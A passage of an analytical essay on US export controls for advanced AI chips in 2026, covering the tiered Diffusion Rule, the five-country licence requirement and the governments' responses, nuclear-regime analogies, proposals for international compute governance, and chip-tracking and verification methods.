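| Middle | Most of the world, including Brazil, Malaysia, Poland and Singapore | A cap for each country of 790 million TPP through 2027, with ways to exceed it |
| Bottom | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

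The middle-tier cap equalled about 50,000 H100s, a third of the number needed for the frontier training run calculated earlier. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards it. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. A data-centre company could apply to become a "validated end user", which required it to report to BIS and meet security standards for its buildings, networks and chips. Approved companies could each buy the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s over two years, enough for two frontier runs at once.

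This version of the chip controls came closer than any other to rewarding buyers for their conduct. A Malaysian company that wanted more chips could read the requirements, meet them, and apply. Buyers would gain access in much the same way under controls meant to restrain AI development.

The resemblance was limited, since the security standards mainly protected chips and model weights from theft and diversion, and a company could meet them without testing its models for dangerous abilities. China would have stayed in the bottom tier whatever safeguards it adopted. American companies faced no cap at home, and those that wanted the widest permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. That condition makes more sense as a way to keep an American lead than to prevent accidents.

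Partners in the middle tier objected to their rank. The rule put 10 European Union members in the top tier and 17 below it, although all 27 share a single market. The European Commission argued that selling chips to any member was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally, had the same cap as countries that had no alliance with the United States. The rule let these governments earn more chips, but they had no say in the ranking or in what would count as good conduct.

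American companies also disliked the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies". BIS said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Most of the obligations on exporters had not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how many companies would have met the security standards to get more chips.

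BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, ending the scheme for earning access to chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rescission removed the tiers, the system for validated data centres and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the US retains jurisdiction over those made abroad.

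### The licence requirement for five countries

On the same day, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says present an unusually high risk of diversion to China and other restricted destinations. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will decide licence applications case by case, considering how effective each country's export controls are and how well its authorities cooperate with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

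The reason for listing the Southeast Asian countries is fairly clear. The Institute for Progress predicted that the region would hold about three-quarters of China's overseas AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not explaining why Brazil is included, and suggests the most likely reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre.

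Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American cloud company each order 2,000 H100s for sites in Johor. The American company can receive its chips without a licence, while the Malaysian company has to wait for BIS to approve the sale. Either company needs a licence under the separate data-centre rule to rent more than 758 of the chips to Chinese customers.

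The exemption has a plausible security reason, because American courts and regulators have jurisdiction over American parent companies. It also favours American business. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) quotes a warning from the Brazilian software association ABES about "unequal conditions of competition" between Brazilian companies and American subsidiaries. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) also predicts an advantage for American cloud companies. BIS could have extended the exemption to any operator that passed an inspection, as the Diffusion Rule would have done for some purchases.

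On 20 November, President Trump also threatened American companies that build abroad with a "tremendous tax" to bring more data centres home, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026). A licence could prevent any diversion that such a tax would prevent, and the tax would mainly affect where the industry invests.

The United Arab Emirates shows how a country's treatment under the export controls can depend on its dealings with Washington. A&O Shearman reports that BIS presumes approval for sales there and gave the country "enhanced favorable treatment" in a separate rule in July 2026. Belfield had described the Emirates as a large chip importer without effective AI regulation. In 2025, however, the country promised the United States stronger protection against diversion, so the better terms may partly reward its conduct. Other governments would find that easier to believe if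 BIS published the standard the Emirates had met.

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. Legal 500 lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under American export rules as possible penalties. The import restrictions could hurt even exporters who have never bought chips. BIS could also put the companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

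The rule affected trade before BIS had decided many applications. According to The Thaiger, the Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had stopped authorising AI server deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. The bank CIMB estimated that, in its worst case, six months of disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

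### How the five governments responded

None of the five governments publicly refused to cooperate in the first two weeks, but they accepted different things.

Malaysia went furthest towards accepting the rule. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", and the government promised to tell data centres not to serve companies on the American blacklist. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once Washington officially communicated them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Two days after BIS announced the rule, he was still asking the United States to clarify it.

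On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysia, not the ones its data centres import, so he did not contradict Amir. But his answer shows that Malaysia will not join an effort to exclude Chinese industry in general.

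Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said it was not Singapore's job to carry out other countries' export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. But he promised action against companies that use Singapore to evade controls and offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips. BIS had already inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's help in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

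In late November Wong said Singapore and the United States were working on a mechanism that would let Washington apply its own controls, the Egyptian news site Elbalad reports. He added that the United States had not supplied all the information Singapore had requested for its investigation of Megaspeed. If so, the United States is also partly responsible for weak cooperation, though BIS will judge licence applications partly on cooperation.

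Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said that the country's use of AI chips broke no international law and described Indonesia as both non-aligned and a friend of the United States (The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026)). Ten days later she announced that ministries would agree on a common position and that the government would strengthen enforcement and negotiate licence terms with the United States. JawaPos reports in *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) that she also asked data centres to identify their customers and find out what they use computing power for. Knowing how customers use the chips could help a regulator find dangerous training runs regardless of who conducts them, which checking nationality cannot do.

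Before the announcement, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said American limits were unlikely to affect his country, according to UDN's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口 泰國專家：資料中心投資恐延宕*. Afterwards, his vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinise data centres that import high-end chips and to act against any that re-exported them. She also wanted talks with the United States "to make sure that the chips are coming".

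Brazil set up a task force to measure the effects of the US restrictions on chip sales. Officials did not rule out challenging the rule or negotiating over it, but they had made no decision by 17 November and were not greatly worried. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports their view that controlling the supply of these chips gives the United States great influence over the market.

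These responses look more like adjustment to American power than support for the rule's purpose. The governments talked about investment, access and their reputations as places to do business, and hardly mentioned the danger of what Chinese companies might train. Malaysia and Singapore do have their own reasons to stop smuggling, since false customs declarations break local law, and both had begun investigations before the rule. Without American pressure, they are more likely to keep fighting smuggling than to keep turning away Chinese customers who rent openly.

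### Whether a seller needs consent

The five governments had no part in writing the rule. BIS put it into force before opening a comment period that runs until January 2027. Foreign governments may comment like anyone else, but BIS does not have to act on their comments. *Chip diplomacy*, a Jakarta Post editorial, warns that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in a rivalry it has little control over.

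Defenders of the controls can reply that a supplier needs nobody's consent to refuse a sale. Malaysia, for example, has no right to Nvidia's chips, so the United States does not wrong it by withholding them. Waiting for every buyer to agree would also give a veto to the governments most likely to misuse the technology.

A country may reasonably withhold exports for its own security, and that applies to China's gallium as much as to American chips. Anyone who condemns one ban and defends the other has to argue about the purpose and effects of each.

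The United States also does more than refuse sales. BIS tells Malaysian companies which customers they may serve with chips they already own, and it threatens to restrict imports from countries whose governments do not police evasion. A seller can set conditions before a sale, but many of these companies bought their chips when renting them to Chinese customers appeared legal. The defence is stronger for new chips, because a buyer who dislikes the conditions can choose not to buy.

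The United States is one of several suppliers. A Taiwanese factory may make an American-designed chip on Dutch machines and add South Korean memory. If a country's part in making a chip gives its government a say in where the chip goes, all four governments have a say. A supplier club would fit that principle better than a rule that the United States writes and extends to the other three.

Countries that only buy chips would still have no say in such a club. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing about access to AI models, advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access and pool computing capacity with their neighbours. Singapore's request for "trusted access" and Indonesia's talks on licence terms could lead to a guarantee for chips, in which a country accepts inspections in return for a dependable supply. Governments might keep such a bargain even after they could buy good chips from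 Huawei, because they would lose that supply by breaking it. For now, a Malaysian company knows only that BIS will judge its application partly by how well the Malaysian government enforces export controls, which the company cannot change.

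## Whether the controls could become shared rules

Exporting countries have formed several groups to withhold dangerous technology, and two of them offer very different models for chip controls. One denied technology to a rival bloc for more than four decades, while the other came to support a treaty that most countries have joined.

### CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan and others joined later. No treaty established CoCom. Its members agreed unanimously on lists of goods, and each enforced them under its own law. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

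The Soviet Union had no general way to earn access to goods on CoCom's control list by accepting limits. CoCom's members did relax the rules for China in the 1980s, but because China had become a counterweight to the Soviet Union. CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. In 1992 the group began requiring, as a general condition of supply, that states without nuclear weapons open all their nuclear material to inspection. China joined in 2004.

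The group's rules support the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Belfield explains that Article III restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The treaty also recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A government that wants to buy a power reactor therefore knows what conditions it must accept.

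The outcomes differed mainly because the Soviet Union was CoCom's target but a founding member of the nuclear group. Both superpowers already had the bomb and neither wanted others to get it, so they gave up little by accepting the nuclear rules. Buyers received something in return for accepting inspections, which were carried out by an international agency rather than a rival government.

The nuclear rules are still unequal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and suppliers have relaxed their conditions for India, an important partner. India never joined the treaty and built up its own nuclear industry while suppliers refused to supply it. In 2008, after India had agreed to open its civilian reactors to the IAEA, suppliers exempted it from their requirement of full inspection.

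The American chip controls resemble CoCom in their treatment of China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better model for an agreement between the United States and China, as suppliers, to keep advanced chips from groups and governments they both fear. Such an agreement would not settle how much computing power the two countries could use themselves.

### How chips differ from fissile material

For inspection purposes, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. No similar quantity of chips marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for any given ability. A chip agreement would therefore need a threshold its members could revise every year or two, and each revision would reopen negotiations.

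A chip agreement would be easier to enforce than the nuclear treaty in one respect. A country that leaves the nuclear treaty keeps any weapons material it has made, and plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. A country that broke a chip agreement would keep its old chips, but they would fall behind within a few years and it would lose access to the next generation.

Civilian use makes AI chips harder to inspect than uranium. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs use about 90 per cent, so an inspector can learn a good deal from a sample. The same H100 can train a translation program or a model that designs pathogens, and an inspector cannot tell which by examining the chip. Ansari adds that border officials can detect radioactive material but not chips. Manufacturers also produce millions of AI chips a year, far more items than nuclear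 inspectors have to track.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal would attach conditions to chips much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty attaches them to reactors. It would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as founding members, since their companies control the supply. Other countries could then join.

Members would regulate frontier AI at home to standards set by a new International AI Agency. Their developers would have to give notice of the largest training runs and assess the risks beforehand, protect model weights from theft, and let independent testers examine a model before its release. Large data centres would report how customers used their chips. Members would also track their advanced chips and refuse to send large quantities to any state the agency had not found compliant.

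In return, a compliant country could buy as many advanced chips as it liked. A country that failed its assessment could fix the problems and ask for another. The agreement would not cover ordinary chips or small amounts of computing power. Unlike the current US rules, these would also bind American developers and would base a buyer's access on its conduct.

Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. First, each advanced chip would receive a unique identity in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Second, a chain of custody would make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and random audits would check the records. Third, manufacturers would add security features to the chips. Access to chips would depend on safeguards only from the fourth phase. Until then, the plan would make the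 existing controls stricter and offer China nothing new.

China would have some reason to accept the final version because, as Belfield points out, it would at least give China a way to earn access to advanced chips. China already regulates AI, so some of the duties would be familiar.

China would have stronger reasons to refuse this arrangement than it had to refuse the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1992 as one of five recognised nuclear powers. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, which would write the standards and then judge whether China met them. China would have to apply to its rivals for permission and let their inspectors into its largest data centres.

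Another part of Belfield's plan weakens the offer. He proposes an American-led public-private project to train frontier models that would exclude China, and suggests that manufacturers might sell their best chips first, or even only, to that project. He writes that both the project and the chips agreement would "continue and deepen" China's exclusion from the frontier. A Chinese government that accepted inspection might then be able to buy only the previous generation of chips. Belfield could make the offer more credible by guaranteeing compliant states the same chips as the project, but that would remove much of the advantage he wants the project to have.

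### A global regime that could pause training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, goes further. It calls for governments to be able to stop all training above an agreed amount of computing power, whoever is doing it. One co-author works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such a halt.

The most direct tool would be a chip that counts its own operations and stops at a limit. A treaty body or national regulator would license each chip for a certain number of operations, and the owner would have to apply for a renewal when they ran out. If a licence covered 10²¹ operations, an H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak would use it up in about 29 days, so a developer would need three renewals to finish a 100-day training run. The regulator or treaty body could pause the run by refusing any of them. This would work even in a data centre with no internet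 connection, because licences can be delivered on a disk.

Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later by paying for a licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add a simple version of compute licensing to existing chips through a firmware update within a year, though a skilled owner might disable it. A version that resists tampering needs new hardware and several years of research. Either version would have to count the total computation across many chips. Otherwise, a developer could split a large training run into smaller ones that each stayed below the limit.

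Governments would reinforce the licences by tracking chips and checking the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. They would also cap how many advanced chips each manufacturer could make. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these caps to American limits on the production of controlled drugs and to the oil cartel OPEC.

A cap on training would offer China more than Belfield's agreement would, because it would stop the leader first. Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations per training run, a Chinese company with 2,900 H100s could do as large a run as an American company with a million. China would lose little of its current capability, while the United States would give up most of its advantage in the largest runs.

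The production quotas would have the opposite effect. The proposal gives the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of who would set them. If they limited worldwide output at present proportions, China would have to stop building the chip industry it is relying on to escape American controls. The proposal also suggests the G7, the OECD or the United Nations to host the body that would write the export rules. Of these, China belongs only to the United Nations, and it would be very unlikely to accept a pause run by the G7 or the OECD.

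The United States might be the first to refuse shared rules, because the Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI and a cap on training would hurt American companies most.

### What location checks, registries and reports can show

Both proposals depend on checking what other countries do with their chips. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for doing this and sorted them into four levels of readiness. Mechanisms are "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" if they need engineering but no basic research. Others still "require R&D", and the "speculative" ones are only ideas.

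| Mechanism | What it can show | What it cannot show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by software | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Who is using the chip, or for what | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Who last reported holding a chip | Whether the report is true | Near-term |
| Physical inspection | Whether the declared chips are on site | What happens between visits | Currently deployable |
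| Provider's records and workload classification | Whether a customer is probably training a model | Runs that the host hides or the customer disguises | Currently deployable where the host cooperates |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Whether the resulting model is dangerous | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | That a given process produced a given model | Runs that the developer never declares | Requires R&D |

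#### Location

A location check works by timing. A server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Belfield says that a chip moved from Europe to China would take a few microseconds longer to answer, but the difference would actually be more than 50 milliseconds, so locating chips this way is easier than he suggests. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

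A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because ordinary network congestion can also delay it. The method is also too coarse near a border. A reply that reached a server in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds could have come from a chip in Vietnam or in southern China. A chip in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

#### Registries and inspections

A registry is only as good as the reports in it, so inspectors need to visit. They do not have to count every chip. If a share f of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check n of them at random, then

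probability of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a data centre declared 10,000 chips but had moved 500 of them elsewhere, inspectors who checked 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the inspectors choose which chips to check and confirm each chip's identity electronically, since the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly staged dummy servers for a visit. A registry of exports would also not cover chips that China makes for itself.

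#### Workloads

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. In one set of tests cited by Ansari, software using this kind of data recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But when training is rare, software this accurate can still flag more other jobs than training runs. If 1 in 100 jobs were AI training and the software misclassified 5 per cent of each kind, then out of 10,000 jobs it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs.

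Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to deceive it. A customer could also split the work among several companies. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, whose training could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate jobs. Sharing records would help companies spot this, but they would have to do so across borders.

Stronger proof would come from the chips themselves, but that technology is much further off. In a protected mode, the H100 can already certify some facts about its work, but this mode does not yet cover many chips working together, as a frontier training run requires. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature.

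A treaty could still work with imperfect hardware. A government with a specialised laboratory might defeat the protection on a single chip, but altering thousands would be very expensive. Ansari therefore recommends the standard nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering has to leave evidence even if nobody can prevent it.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

The United States may soon require, for its own purposes, a security mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to impose this requirement. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that chipmakers would also have to pass on credible information about diversion.

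On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. His was the last approval needed to include it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which covers sales of Blackwell chips, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies, then apply the limits to foreign companies whether or not the allies agreed, whereas CoCom needed every member's agreement.

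The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among methods ranging from location signals to "periodic on-site audits". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that companies can prepare for periodic visits and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers support the point. The bill does not stop Commerce from choosing random visits.

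The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

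On 30 November Nvidia announced wider compliance programmes "to strengthen oversight of how its technology is sold, deployed and accessed worldwide". It will require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026), the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and will make BIS audits easier. Nvidia will also keep inspecting sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer.

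CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese account of reporting by The Register, explains how Nvidia can check where its data-centre chips are. Nvidia gives each chip a digital certificate during manufacturing. Software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate, and sends them to Nvidia, which can compare the result with the location on the export licence.

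This should expose an operator that secretly moves chips after installing the software. It does little against a buyer who resells servers before switching them on, although the lack of a signal from them may prompt an inspection. The 100,000 chips are also fewer than the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in 2025 alone.

The software has a larger defect as a basis for shared rules, because its information goes to an American company and the American government. TASS's *Nvidia commits to safeguards* quotes Jensen Huang describing the purpose as protecting national security and "advancing U.S. technological leadership". An international agency could use the same technique, but it would have to receive the readings itself, and American data centres would have to send them too.

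#### Chinese suspicion

China objected to chip tracking before Nvidia required it of anyone. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. The Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy from Huawei, which the accusation encouraged, so it is hard to know how much of the concern was sincere.

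The concern is reasonable in any case, because a chip that reports its location to an American company also reveals to the United States where China keeps its computing power. Location software may also be the first step towards remote control. The Israeli news site ynet reports that Foster plans another bill early in 2027 under which a chip would run only with a valid licence. He wants this because a location signal shows smuggling only after it has happened and cannot switch the chip off. The United States could use the same power to shut down a foreign data centre during an unrelated dispute.

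The IAEA cannot shut down a country's reactors, but some researchers propose chips that would shut down only if several governments agreed, so that neither the United States nor China could disable the other's chips on its own. Ansari rates that idea as speculative, and nobody has built a prototype.

### Whether scarcity helps or hurts the chance of a bargain

Supporters of the controls say China would have no reason to accept inspection if it could buy all the chips it wanted. Belfield argues that keeping and strengthening the controls "preserves the option" of using them later to support international safeguards. On this view, governments can decide later what to ask of China, and their control of the chip supply gives them time to build an agency and agree on standards.

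Critics reply that this leverage weakens while governments wait. A Chinese factory built because of the controls will still be there after the United States lifts them, and today's suppliers will have no say over the chips it makes. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which finds that very strict controls can speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones encourage evasion.

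If the United States offered China a million H200s a year in return for safeguards, it would nearly double the new supply from Chinese companies, which will make chips equal to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that a 13-fold increase in training compute is worth a year of progress. If that rate is right, the offer would be worth roughly three months of progress. Once China made the equivalent of 5 million H100s a year, the same offer would be worth less than one month.

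But if the United States increased its offer as fast as Chinese output grew, the offer would still be worth three months of that output. Whether American leverage shrinks therefore depends on whether Chinese output grows faster than American output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia by 2028. If that forecast is right, supporters are correct that the United States will still have something valuable to sell.

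Stopping a dangerous training run, by contrast, depends on how many chips China has in total. The 2026 output of China's own factories is tiny beside Nvidia's, but on paper it is enough for seven training runs of the size calculated earlier. An agreement among today's suppliers could slow China's progress, but it could not guarantee that no such run takes place there. That would require China to take part as a supplier, as the Soviet Union did in the nuclear group.

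Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which could help verify shared rules, needs 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread widely. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks suppliers could lose their ability to impose such features by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are rough, but on the pessimistic assumptions the metering would be widespread too late.

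Some of the pressure comes from distributed training rather than Chinese factories. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected over the ordinary internet. Those models are far from the frontier, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with it. If it can, large training runs will become harder to detect in every country, including those that were never under export controls.

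Waiting therefore makes most sense for someone who expects the gap in chips to widen and training to stay in large data centres. Someone who doubts either would want to make China an offer sooner, using the checks that already exist. A first agreement could cover rented chips in Malaysia or Singapore, where inspectors could count the hardware and the operator could report large training runs, without inspections in China. Chinese developers would get computing power that they could otherwise lose under the November 2026 rule, and the operator could end the contract if they broke the terms. China might still refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could cut off, but its answer would show whether a shortage of chips can lead it to accept any safeguards.
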